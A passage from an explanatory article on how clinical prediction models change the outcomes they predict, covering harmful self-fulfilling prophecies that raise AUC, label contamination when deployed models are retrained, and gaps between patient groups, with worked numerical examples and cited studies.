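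The same prediction can be self-fulfilling in one hospital and self-defeating in another, depending on how clinicians respond to it. A predicted 60% risk of death might lead one team to treat a patient more intensively and another to stop treatment. The model's developers may not control that decision.

### How a harmful model can keep its AUC

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) opens with the example of a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who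 benefited. Their survival gets worse, and the model separates the two groups even more clearly than before.

Their proof makes four main assumptions.

- Patients differ in a single yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth.
- Before the model, the hospital treated everyone or no one.
- The hospital now treats only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and this includes one group but not the other.
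- The mix of patients does not change.

They call a model harmful if either group has worse outcomes than under the old policy, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment.

A hypothetical example with two groups of 100 patients shows how a model's predictions can change outcomes. At first the hospital treats everyone, and 60 patients die in group A and 40 in group B. A model trained on these records gives everyone in group A a 60% risk of death and everyone in group B a 40% risk. The hospital then reserves the treatment for patients with a risk below 50%. Among the next 100 patients in each group, 80 die in group A, which no longer gets the treatment, and 40 die in group B, which still does.

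The AUC is the share of pairs, each with one patient who died and one who survived, that the model ranks correctly. Two patients from the same group have equal predictions, so they tie, and the pair counts as half.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths (A + B) | 60 + 40 = 100 | 80 + 40 = 120 |
| Survivors (A + B) | 40 + 60 = 100 | 20 + 60 = 80 |
| All pairs | 100 × 100 = 10,000 | 120 × 80 = 9,600 |
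| Correct pairs (death in A, survivor in B) | 60 × 60 = 3,600 | 80 × 60 = 4,800 |
| Ties | 60 × 40 + 40 × 60 = 4,800 | 80 × 20 + 40 × 60 = 4,000 |
| AUC | (3,600 + 2,400) / 10,000 = 0.60 | (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600 = 0.71 |

The new policy has caused 20 additional deaths, but the AUC has risen from 0.60 to 0.71. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose the hospital had a new drug that no one had received, and gave it to group A based on the model's predictions. If deaths in group A fell from 60 to 45, the AUC would fall from 0.60 to 0.53, because the two groups' risks would be closer together.

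Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out every combination. They assume that only one group's treatment changes, so the AUC rises if the gap between the groups' outcomes widens. Either the group with the better prognosis has improved or the group with the worse prognosis has deteriorated, and the old policy shows which.

| New policy | Old policy | A higher AUC means | A lower AUC means |
|---|---|---|---|
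| Treat patients with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

They also prove that if a treatment helps both groups, giving it only to patients with a good prognosis never lowers the AUC. This is true however accurate the model was on past data, so a successful validation study doesn't rule out harm. In their numerical experiments, the AUC of harmful models stayed the same or rose, in some cases by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between the groups.

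Doctors do use prognosis this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis aggressive treatment that is unlikely to help. But their proof covers a much simpler setting than most hospitals, where doctors already treat some patients and not others, and models have dozens of inputs. They leave those cases to later work and advise against using their table instead of a proper evaluation before deployment.

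### What calibration can reveal

Calibration did fail in the example. The model predicted 60 deaths in group A and 80 occurred. A hospital that checked calibration would notice the difference, but might conclude that its patients had become sicker. To find the cause, it would have to look at who was getting the treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, deploying it did not change any group's death rate. Calibration before deployment means that the model's prediction for each group equalled the group's death rate under the old treatment policy. Calibration afterwards means that the same prediction equals the death rate under the new policy, so the two rates must be equal. Either the group's treatment did not change, or it changed and made no difference to the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment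 decisions.

A model whose calibration stays stable can still be useful, because the theorem concerns only the outcome that the model predicts. If radiotherapy doesn't prolong some patients' lives, a model that leads doctors to withhold it from them leaves their survival unchanged and spares them the side effects. Withholding a scarce treatment from a patient it wouldn't help also makes it available to someone else. The theorem does show that stable calibration can't be evidence that a model has saved lives.

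Stable calibration also cannot rule out harm in a real hospital, where other things change at the same time. If better nursing had prevented 20 deaths in group A while the loss of treatment caused 20, 60 patients would still have died and the model would have looked perfectly calibrated throughout.

Performative risk is no better as a measure of benefit. Suppose the error is the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, with death as 1 and survival as 0. In the example, the average error falls from 0.24 to 0.22 after the hospital withholds treatment. A model that predicted an 80% risk for group A from the start would lead to the same decisions and the same 120 deaths, but with an average error of 0.20 and perfect calibration after deployment. A model can therefore lower its performative risk by making outcomes easier to predict, even if they are worse for patients. A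 predictor can also be calibrated on the outcomes it induces and still have the highest performative risk, as *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows.

### When past care was worse for one group

A self-fulfilling prediction creates inequity when poor care caused a group's poor recorded outcomes. Suppose patients in group A were no sicker than patients in group B but reached a specialist later, and this delay caused the 20 extra deaths. The model's 60% prediction is correct, and death is a reliable label, so neither a test against the records nor a better label would reveal a problem. But the hospital treats the effect of late referral as a reason to withhold treatment, and the gap in death rates doubles from 20 percentage points to 40.

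The harm can continue after the original injustice has ended. If group A's patients now reached specialists as quickly as group B's, 40 in 100 would die with treatment, as in group B. The model would still give them a 60% risk, and the hospital would still refuse to treat them.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe this route from poor past care to withheld treatment, but only as a possibility. There is good evidence of poor past care in cardiac arrest. Boulton and Brown (2025), in *Deprivation and adverse outcomes from cardiac arrest*, report growing international evidence that poorer people and ethnic minorities receive worse care at each stage of resuscitation and have worse outcomes. A meta-analysis of US studies, *Racial disparities, comorbidities, and low body mass index reduce survival*, found that white patients' odds of surviving to leave hospital after resuscitation were 1.36 times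 those of Black patients. If 20% of Black patients survived, about 25% of white patients would. A model trained on such records could correctly predict worse survival for Black patients.

Clinicians won't necessarily give up on these patients sooner. Raymond-King, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied 93,843 patients who had a cardiac arrest in hospital in *Race and Ethnicity and Early Do Not Attempt Resuscitation Orders*. Black, Hispanic and American Indian or Alaska Native patients were less likely than white patients to have an early order against further resuscitation. Such orders can reflect the wishes of patients and families as well as the prognosis. The study was not about AI, and the pattern could still reverse if a hospital started to limit treatment based on predicted survival.

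### Evidence from patients in a coma

The ECMO, sepsis and radiotherapy examples are all hypothetical. The best real evidence of self-fulfilling prediction comes from the care of patients who remain comatose after cardiac arrest, where the predictions come from doctors and bedside tests. If the tests suggest severe brain damage, doctors and the family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies.

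The link from prediction to death is well documented. In a cohort described in *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, almost all deaths from brain injury occurred after doctors withdrew treatment. Doctors also limited treatment early in about a third of the patients whose prognosis was indeterminate. Guidelines recommend waiting at least 72 hours before prognosis, but *Preliminary Prognostication for Good Neurological Outcomes* cites reports that withdrawal often happens earlier.

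It is much harder to find out how many of these patients would have recovered. Mertens, King and colleagues explain why in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (2021). If a test wrongly indicates a good outcome, treatment continues, the patient does badly, and doctors discover the error. If it wrongly indicates a poor outcome and doctors withdraw treatment, the patient dies and the test appears to have been right. One standard test checks whether an electrical pulse applied to a nerve produces a response in the brain. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimate that 7.7% of patients who could recover wrongly get a bad result. If doctors always withdrew treatment after a bad result, about eight of every 100 patients who could have recovered would die, and the records would show no false positives.

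These hidden errors can carry over to new tests. Suppose researchers develop a machine learning model that reads brain activity, and hide its results from the treating doctors so that the results cannot influence care. The doctors still withdraw treatment based on the older tests. If an older test was wrong about a patient, the new model would be marked correct for repeating the mistake and wrong for predicting recovery. Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies reported even hiding the results from the treating doctors.

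Continuing treatment for everyone would expose the errors, but it could leave some patients alive in a condition they would not have wanted. Researchers therefore look for patients whose treatment continued anyway. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks (*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, 2026). A year later, 33 had a good outcome.

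In the first week, single tests sometimes wrongly predicted a poor outcome for patients who recovered. Eye reflexes did so in 5 of 29 of these patients, and brain-wave recordings in 2 of 19. By the end of the second week, these figures had fallen to 1 of 33 and 0 of 20, and no patient with two or more bad results recovered well. The samples are small, so even with no errors among 20 patients, the true false positive rate could be as high as 17%. But a Korean and an Italian study also found no false positives for recommended pairs of tests, in settings where withdrawal had little or no influence on the results.

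Goetze and colleagues also examined 39 patients they had excluded because doctors withdrew treatment early. On average, these patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who had poor outcomes despite continued treatment. This suggests that most would not have recovered well, but it can't show what would have happened to any one patient. Together, the studies provide good evidence that early decisions based on one test could cause avoidable deaths, and that repeated, combined testing greatly reduces the risk. None of them followed an AI model in use, so they show that the mechanism exists but not how often AI triggers it.

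Direct evidence of self-defeating prediction is also limited. In the one-year trial described earlier, cardiac arrest was less common when clinicians responded promptly to alerts. This fits the pattern, but the clinicians chose which alerts to act on.

### Predicting outcomes under a stated treatment

One remedy is for the model to estimate each patient's risk of death both with and without the treatment, instead of a single risk. In the two-group example, suppose the model gave group A a 60% risk with treatment and 80% without, and group B a 40% risk with treatment and 45% without. A hospital with enough treatment for only 100 patients would see that group A benefits more. Treating group A would lead to 105 deaths in total, compared with 120 if the hospital treated group B.

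Balcarcel and colleagues call this prediction under intervention and recommend training such models on data from randomised trials. Where no trial exists, developers can use ordinary records, but they must adjust for every reason some patients received the treatment and others did not. If doctors gave it mainly to stronger patients and the records don't capture strength, the treatment will appear to work better than it does. No statistical test can confirm that the adjustment is complete. Adjustment cannot help if every patient was treated, as at the hospital in the example, because the data then contain no information about what happens without treatment.

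These models are also hard to check, because each patient either receives the treatment or does not, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. *Making predictions under interventions*, a study of heart disease risk in New Zealand, calls validation an outstanding challenge for this reason. Similarly, *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario*, a study of prostate cancer, concludes that its method needs additional, untestable assumptions to estimate risks under a hypothetical treatment when real treatments have changed.

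### Randomised trials of a model's use

The most reliable way to find out whether a model helps patients is to assign its use at random and compare patients' outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster trials, in which only some caregivers have access to the model. Comparing a hospital before and after it adopts a model is cheaper, but other treatments may have changed at the same time.

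Trials are expensive and hard to organise, and can take several years. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that patients and practice may change so much in that time that the model is out of date when the results appear. The results may also not apply to other hospitals.

Trials must also be large, particularly to answer questions about equity. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 5% to 4%, a trial needs about 6,700 patients with the model and 6,700 without, and more if it randomises whole wards. To detect the same effect within a group that makes up a tenth of the patients, it needs ten times as many patients overall. A trial of ordinary size could therefore find an average benefit and miss harm to a minority.

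### Measuring accuracy when treatment changes outcomes

A hospital may also want to know whether a model's predictions are still accurate, apart from the effect of the treatment they prompt. It could hide the model's output for a random sample of patients and test the predictions on them. Ansari and colleagues object that once a model is part of standard care, hiding its output may put those patients at risk.

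They propose estimating how many events the model has prevented and adding these back. In the sepsis example, the measured PPV was 20%. If other evidence shows that the treatment lowers the risk of low blood pressure by 30 percentage points among patients with alerts, the corrected PPV is 20% + 30%, or 50%, the true figure. The method worked well in simulations. It requires a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, which depends on the same untestable assumption about who gets treated. It also assumes the model influences care only through its alerts.

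A trial of the treatment itself avoids that assumption. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) uses a trial at Michigan Medicine that randomly assigned 1,518 discharged patients to receive a follow-up phone call or no call. The hospital wanted to know whether a model from Epic predicted readmission better than the LACE index, the score it already used. The patients who weren't called provide a fair test because they received no call that might have prevented readmission, but using only those patients discards more than half of the data.

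Chen and colleagues recover the rest by reweighting the patients who got a call, and average two ways of doing so.

1. They use the patients without calls to estimate each person's risk of readmission if nobody phones. A patient with an estimated risk of 30% then counts as 0.3 of a readmitted patient and 0.7 of one who stayed at home.
2. They start from what actually happened after the calls and correct for the calls' estimated effect. If a call lowers a patient's risk by 10 percentage points, they add back 0.1 of a readmission.

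The standard method needed a trial of more than 1,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the Epic model's advantage, while the new method needed 200. Averaging the AUCs of the two arms needed about 500, but that approach is biased and can favour the wrong model. In a separate test on antibiotic resistance data, averaging ranked models less accurately than the standard method did.

The saving depends on good estimates of each patient's risk and of the effect of the call, and these will be harder to get for small groups. The figure of 200 also comes from repeated sampling of one trial, so other hospitals may save less. The trial also withheld calls that the hospital already made routinely from some patients who might have benefited.

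A more precise AUC also wouldn't show which score prevents more readmissions. The Epic model may rank patients better by their risk of readmission, but a phone call may not help the highest-risk patients most. To compare the scores' effects on readmissions, the hospital would have to choose at random which score it uses to decide whom to call.

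## Whether retraining repairs a model or compounds its errors

Once clinicians act on a model's predictions, the hospital's later records no longer show what would have happened without the model. Developers would normally use those records to retrain the model, which means fitting it again on newer data. The argument that retraining cures performance drift has four premises.

1. The new data represent today's patients.
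2. The labels in the new data are sound.
3. The improvement reaches every patient group.
4. The update introduces no new errors.

If all four premises hold, the retrained model will be better than the old one for everyone. The premise about labels is the hardest to check, because a model retrained on corrupted labels can score well when developers test it against those labels.

### Whether newer data represent today's patients

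Newer data often help. Among the Boston intensive care patients, the age of the training data mattered more than the training method. Bilionis and colleagues also found a benefit in their study of 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes. Their models used glucose monitor readings to predict high-risk weeks, defined as those with more than three episodes of very high glucose lasting at least three hours.

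One study divided each of four datasets into six batches by date and compared four strategies: never retraining, retraining on the latest batch, retraining on all past batches, and retraining on a random sample of past data about the size of one batch. The average AUC was 0.64 to 0.65 with retraining on all past data, 0.60 to 0.61 with retraining on the latest batch, and 0.59 to 0.62 with no retraining.

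The random sample of past data was about the same size as the latest batch and did as well as all the past data, so size alone does not explain why the latest batch did worse. Each patient belonged to only one batch, so the patients in one batch may have differed from those in the next. The most recent patients were therefore a worse guide to future patients than a mixture of older and newer ones.

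A model may also influence the records made after its launch, a drawback of recent data that these experiments did not include. Using only records from before the launch avoids that influence, but those records are getting older.

### How a false alarm becomes a recorded case

Label contamination occurs when the effects of a model's earlier predictions corrupt the labels later used to retrain it. Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated this with intensive care data in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020). When clinicians fully trusted the model, its false positive rate grew with every update.

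*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) studies one cause in detail. A false alarm can be self-fulfilling. For example, a model wrongly rates a patient as terminally ill, doctors switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient dies. The record of that death becomes training data. The researchers describe this process with a simple rule.

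- A patient who would have died anyway gets a positive label.
- A patient who would have survived and triggered no alarm gets a negative label.
- A patient who would have survived but triggered a false alarm gets a positive label with probability *p*.

Let *p* be the probability that a false alarm leads to the outcome the model predicted. It is 0 if clinicians catch every false alarm or the alarms do no harm. Error amplification is the decline in a model's performance as developers repeatedly retrain it on labels that include these outcomes, until it predicts its own earlier outputs instead of patients' true risk.

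In most of the experiments, the researchers set *p* to 1, which assumes that a hospital acts automatically on every prediction. They used about 31,000 records from the Boston hospital to predict death within 48 hours. They trained neural networks on the first three years of data, then retrained them every year and tested them on the next year's patients.

The networks deteriorated faster when their initial false positive rate was higher. The threshold that maximised the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, gave a false positive rate of 19%. A stricter threshold, with a rate of 9%, had a slightly lower F1 score at first but led to better models after a few years. More complex networks also deteriorated faster at a high false positive rate, because they could fit the corrupted labels more closely. With clean labels and enough data, the most complex network had done better than the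 simplest.

Keeping the original training data slowed the damage. Suppose a developer has 10,000 records from before a model's launch and 20,000 from after it. If 1,000 of the later records have wrong labels, they make up 3.3% of all the records but 5% of the later ones. In the experiments, frequent updates did no more harm than rare ones if the developer kept all the data, but they did more harm if each update discarded the oldest records. A hospital that drops old data to keep its model current as its patients change may therefore increase the share of wrong labels in the training data.

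The usual test before launch is a silent trial, in which a model runs on current patients but clinicians don't see its output. Such a trial cannot reveal this problem because the model's errors can't affect care.

### One cycle in two patient groups

Adam and colleagues did not compare patient groups, but their rule implies that contamination can create a gap between groups where none existed. Suppose 10% of patients in each of two groups would have the outcome without the model, and the model correctly flags 60% of them. Its false positive rate is 5% in group A and 15% in group B, and *p* is 1.

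| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would have the outcome without the model | 100 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 60 | 60 |
| False alarms | 45 | 135 |
| Recorded with the outcome | 145 (14.5%) | 235 (23.5%) |
| True PPV | 57% | 31% |
| PPV according to the records | 100% | 100% |
| True sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity according to the records | 72% | 83% |

The groups had the same true risk, but their recorded rates now differ by 9 percentage points. A model retrained on these records will learn that group B is at much higher risk. If clinicians prevented half of the false alarms from doing harm (*p* = 0.5), the recorded rates would be 12.25% and 16.75%.

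An audit of the records would miss the problem. Every alert appears to have been right, so the model seems to satisfy predictive parity perfectly. It also seems more sensitive in group B, where it harmed three times as many patients.

### When a prevented outcome counts as an error

A correct prediction can also corrupt a model's labels when it is self-defeating, meaning that it prompts treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. The patient's record then shows dangerous test results followed by recovery. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) call this a label inversion in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*. Adam and colleagues treat it as a separate problem from error amplification because it starts with a correct prediction.

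Suppose 100 patients share a pattern of test results, and 50 of them would deteriorate without early treatment. After the model raises alerts, staff prevent 20 of the 50 cases, so the records show a risk of 30%. A model retrained on these records will predict 30%. If the alert threshold is 40%, the alerts stop, and the share of such patients who deteriorate returns to 50%. The next retraining may then bring the alerts back.

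Staff can also respond to alerts differently for different groups. If both groups had a 50% risk without intervention, and staff prevented 30 cases per 100 patients in group A and 10 in group B, the recorded risks would be 20% and 40%. A retrained model that could tell the groups apart would stop raising alerts for group A, even though that group had benefited more from them.

Liley and colleagues (2021) analysed such updates mathematically in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. Adam and colleagues say the framework accounts for the model's role in preventing outcomes and for a hospital's limited capacity to intervene, but they object that some of the proposed solutions are impractical because developers would have to model the interventions.

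Vaid and colleagues simulated the effect with data on 130,000 critical care admissions from the Boston hospital and the Mount Sinai system in New York. They varied the share of correct alerts that led staff to prevent the outcome. In the published results, according to HealthDay (2023), a model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, with sensitivity fixed at 90%.

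These losses are relative. In absolute terms, specificity in the 2022 version fell from 0.44 to 0.27 when staff prevented only 5% of the deaths that the model correctly predicted. That drop would raise false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 patients who survived. AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance levelled off after one or two retrainings.

Prevented deaths may not account for all of this loss. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of patients whom the model had correctly rated low-risk, to represent patients whom staff neglected because of that rating. The researchers kept the altered outcomes when they tested the retrained models, so part of the decline may reflect misleading test labels rather than worse predictions.

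A deployed model can also contaminate the training data of a new model, even if the new model's developers have never deployed one. In a second simulation, Vaid and colleagues assumed that a hospital was already using a model to predict kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When staff prevented half of the correctly predicted kidney injuries, 185 of those 404 deaths no longer appeared in the data, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. To correct for this, its developers would have needed the hospital to record which predictions staff acted on.

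### What the Toronto study observed and what it simulated

The Vaid simulations required an assumption about how often alerts prevent harm. In 2025, Colacci, Adam and colleagues in Toronto tried to estimate this for CHARTwatch, a model that has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of St Michael's Hospital since October 2020. For *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, they surveyed clinicians and reviewed the records for 100 consecutive alerts.

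Clinicians had already expected deterioration in 36 cases, agreed with the alert in 30 and disagreed in 34. Whether they agreed was associated with what they did next, such as ordering tests or starting treatment. These are observations from real care, but all of the study's results on retraining come from simulations.

The team simulated retraining with several rates of prevention and judged that 10% fitted CHARTwatch best. At that rate, each retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses accumulated. If each retraining lowered the AUC by the full 2%, an AUC of 0.80 would fall to about 0.72 after five retrainings.

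The 10% rate is itself an estimate, because a survey or a patient's chart can show that staff acted and the patient stayed stable, but not that the patient would otherwise have deteriorated. Still, the result suggests a much smaller loss per update than in Vaid and colleagues' worst case. The two studies used different patients and outcomes, which may explain some of the difference, as may the deaths from neglect in the earlier simulation.

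A small loss could still outweigh the benefit of frequent retraining. In the Hong Kong study of intensive care, nine years of newer data raised the AUC by less than 0.03. If contamination there reduced performance by nearly 2% per update, the loss from two updates could exceed that gain. The comparison is rough because the hospitals and predictions differ, but it shows why a fixed retraining schedule may be a bad idea for a model that drifts slowly.

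Ansari and colleagues warn that a hospital may also retrain a model when nothing is wrong with it, because successful treatment makes an accurate model look worse. The hospital would then replace a sound model with one trained on labels that the first model's success had altered.

### Whether repeated retraining settles down

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) is more optimistic. He proves that repeated retraining can converge even when a model strongly influences its own data, as long as part of the outcome, which he calls the stable signal, does not depend on the model.

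In a simple version, let *s* be a patient's recorded risk if the model had no influence, and suppose each extra point of predicted risk adds *β* points to the recorded risk. A model retrained on enough data will then predict

new prediction = *s* + *β* × old prediction.

If *s* is 10% and *β* is 0.6, an initial prediction of 10% becomes 16%, then 19.6%, then 21.8%, and settles at *s* / (1 − *β*), or 25%. If *β* is 1 or more, the predictions keep growing. Hardt's remedy is regularisation, which penalises large predictions during training. A penalty of *δ* divides the right-hand side of the equation by 1 + *δ*, so the predictions settle whenever *β* is between zero and 1 + *δ*.

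Predictions can converge to the wrong values. If *β* is the same for everyone, the model eventually ranks patients correctly, but the predicted risks may be too high or too low. If *β* differs between groups, even the ranking can be wrong. Suppose *s* is 10% in both groups, but *β* is 0.2 in group A and 0.6 in group B, where clinicians follow the model more closely. The predictions settle at 12.5% for group A and 25% for group B. With a penalty of *δ* = 1, they settle at 5.6% and 7.1%, which narrows the gap but makes both predictions too low.

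Hardt's theorem is a good reason to doubt that retraining must end in runaway error. It is less reassuring about equity, because a stable gap between groups could last indefinitely. The stable signal may also be the wrong target. For the care-management algorithm, that signal could include the lower spending on Black patients that made cost a poor label.

### Clinical notes drafted by language models

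Clinical notes can create a similar loop. A language model can draft a note from a recorded consultation, and once a doctor signs the note, it becomes part of the patient's record. Developers may later use that record to train another model.

Research outside medicine supports part of this concern. Hardt cites several studies in which models repeatedly trained on generated text lost some of the variety of the original text or degenerated in other ways. He also cites evidence that fresh or accumulated human text can keep repeated training stable, and he reaches the same conclusion in his own analysis of language models.

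Suppose doctors mention a symptom in 10% of their notes. Each drafting model mentions it one-fifth less often than the notes it was trained on, and doctors don't notice the omissions. If developers train each new model only on drafted notes, the share of notes that mention the symptom falls to 8%, then 6.4%, and eventually approaches zero. If doctors write half of the training notes without a draft, the share falls to 9%, then 8.6%, and settles at about 8.3%. The doctors' own notes keep the symptom from disappearing but do not restore the missing mentions.

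Drafts could worsen inequity if they omit more about some patients, such as those who speak through an interpreter or describe their symptoms in unusual ways. A later model could then underestimate these patients' illness, as with missed diagnoses in the chest X-ray records. The results Hardt cites make this plausible but do not show that it has happened in clinical records.

### Whether every group gains

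Even with sound labels, an update can help some patients more than others, as recalibration did in the Veterans Affairs study. The diabetes study provides evidence on full retraining. The table shows the average AUC and average gap in sensitivity between groups (in percentage points).

| Strategy | AUC | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Gap by caregiver's education | Gap by household income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
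| No retraining | 0.59–0.62 | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Latest batch | 0.60–0.61 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Random sample of past data | 0.64–0.65 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

Bilionis and colleagues write that retraining on the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups, but their averages only partly support this. That strategy had the largest sensitivity gap by age but the smallest by sex. Its education gap was larger than with the other two retraining strategies but smaller than with no retraining.

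Retraining on all past data narrowed every sensitivity gap in the table. But the gap in AUC by caregiver's education was 0.10 with this strategy and 0.07 without retraining, so whether retraining narrows a gap depends on the measure. The averages have no confidence intervals, and they ignore the direction of each gap, which inflates small differences. The study is reasonable evidence for keeping older data, but it does little to show that any one strategy is fairest.

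Collecting more data, another common remedy, can also fail. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) used records from 12 US hospitals. Tan and colleagues trained models on 1,000 intensive care patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from the same or another hospital, and measured the change in accuracy for each racial group.

At one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy overall and for Black and white patients, but usually reduced it for patients whose race was recorded as "other". At another, accuracy improved for white patients but sometimes fell for Black patients, even when the new data came from the same hospital. Choosing a source with more patients from a group did not reliably help that group, nor did choosing a source whose patients looked similar.

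The best guide to retraining's effect on a group was whether the new data brought the model's predicted death rate for that group closer to the true one. If a model predicts that 12% of a group will die and 20% do, it must be wrong about at least 8% of the group. But a hospital needs reliable outcome data for the group to compare these rates, and would choose the wrong source of new data if the labels were contaminated.

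Some of the reported drops in accuracy are based on very few patients. Only about 5% of patients at the first hospital were in the "other" group, so a test set of 400 would include about 20 of them, and one extra error would lower the group's accuracy by 5 points. In another experiment, at the Boston hospital, adding emergency patients to the training data lowered accuracy for Black patients with urgent admissions by 4.2 points. There were only 17 such patients, so the drop is equivalent to less than one patient. Tan and colleagues give good reason to check every group after adding data, but little basis for predicting which group's accuracy will fall.

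### Predictions that change for the same patient

Retraining can also change a patient's prediction when nothing about the patient has changed. In the diabetes study, up to 7% of predictions flipped between high and low risk from one model version to the next. Frequent flips affected 5.4% of patients from lower-income households and 3.6% from higher-income ones. They were also more common among female patients (5.2%) than male patients (4.2%), and among older children (4.2%) than younger ones (1.3%). With 496 participants, most of these differences represent a few people.

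When retraining flips a prediction, it can correct an earlier mistake, but some flips are arbitrary. Bilionis and colleagues compared models that were almost equally accurate and found that pairs of them disagreed on about 20% to 32% of predictions. Whether a child got a warning could therefore depend on which of these models the developer happened to choose.

The team also tried withholding predictions for patients who did not resemble the training data. This generally improved accuracy on the remaining predictions, but it did not reliably narrow the gaps. Among patients from lower-income households, 8.4% were missing more than a tenth of their weekly predictions, compared with 5.3% of patients from higher-income households.

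A model that keeps learning can also suddenly perform worse when new data overwrite what it learned earlier. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023) describe this risk, known as catastrophic forgetting, in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*.

### Remedies for contaminated labels

Developers can try to remove the affected records, correct for them, or collect labels that the model did not influence.

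Removing individual bad labels is difficult. Adam and colleagues tested several methods for finding them, including one that checks whether a model improves when a given record is left out. On a dataset of credit risks, no method found the contaminated labels better than chance. The most effective approach on the hospital data was to drop every new patient the model had flagged, whether or not the flag was right.

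In the two-group example, that would remove 105 patients from group A and 195 from group B. Only 40 patients with the outcome would remain in each group, so the recorded risk would be 4.5% in group A and 5.0% in group B, about half the true 10%. The false gap between the groups would nearly disappear, but a developer would need the older data, or another correction, to restore the right level of risk.

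Colacci and colleagues dropped from the retraining data only patients who had an alert but not the outcome, since treatment might have prevented it. In their simulations, this reduced the loss of AUC. However, every flagged patient left in the data then has the outcome, which could make the retrained model's risk estimates far too high. The rule would also keep false alarms that became self-fulfilling, so it suits cases where treatment prevents the outcome but not cases where retraining amplifies errors.

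A statistical correction keeps all the records. Adam and colleagues borrowed one from Hausman and colleagues, who developed it for errors such as dishonest survey answers. If *f* is the model's false positive rate and *p* is 1, then

recorded risk = *f* + (1 − *f*) × true risk.

For group A, this gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%, as in the table. Working backwards from 14.5% and 23.5% with each group's own false positive rate gives the true risk of 10% in both groups. But a developer who used the average false positive rate of 10% for everyone would estimate true risks of 5% and 15%. The correction therefore requires an accurate false positive rate for each group, measured before the model influenced any care.

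Another option is to add an input that records whether staff acted on a prediction. Vaid and colleagues tried this, and also tried dropping the affected patients instead, but neither method fully restored specificity. Ansari and colleagues explain how such an input can make matters worse. Treated patients are often sicker, so a model may learn that treatment is a sign of higher risk, even when the treatment prevented the outcome.

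Hiding the predictions for a random sample of patients avoids both kinds of contamination, but it puts those patients at risk and provides little information about small groups. If a hospital with 10,000 patients a year hides predictions for 5% of them, and 10% have the outcome, it gets 50 cases a year, with only five from a group that makes up a tenth of the patients. The hospital could hide predictions for more patients from that group, but the group would then bear more of the risk.

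Adam and colleagues suggest a less drastic check. Clinicians would record their opinion on each patient in a random sample just before and just after seeing the prediction, to show how much the model influenced them. Developers could then leave out patients whose predictions seemed unreliable. This keeps the warnings in place, but a clinician's first opinion may be wrong, and the extra work limits how many patients the check can cover.

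### Remedies for gaps between groups

Recalibrating a model separately for each group can correct average predicted risks that are too high or too low. It does not improve the ranking of patients within a group, and its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the labels. In the two-group example, recalibration would match group B's predictions to the incorrect rate of 23.5%, and a later calibration test by group would show no problem.

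Recalibrating all patients together has a different weakness, because it can help one group while harming others. Tan and colleagues adjusted predictions with a single curve fitted to all patients. With the worst choice of added data, accuracy for white patients went from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 1.2. The loss grew from 4.1 to 5.9 points for Black patients and from 3.4 to 13.0 points for patients in the "other" group. The researchers write that combining added data with calibration improved the worst results on average, but in these figures only white patients benefited.

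Group-aware training changes how much each group counts while the model is learning. Developers can repeat records from a small group, give them more weight, or train the model to do as well as possible for the group with the worst results. Repeating records adds no new information, and the model may learn accidental patterns among the few patients whose records are repeated. Extra weight also applies to wrong labels, so if a developer gave group B's records double weight, the model would fit that group's 135 false cases more closely too.

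A developer who adjusts a model for each group before cleaning the labels may build the model's earlier errors into the adjustment.

### Advice that changes between versions

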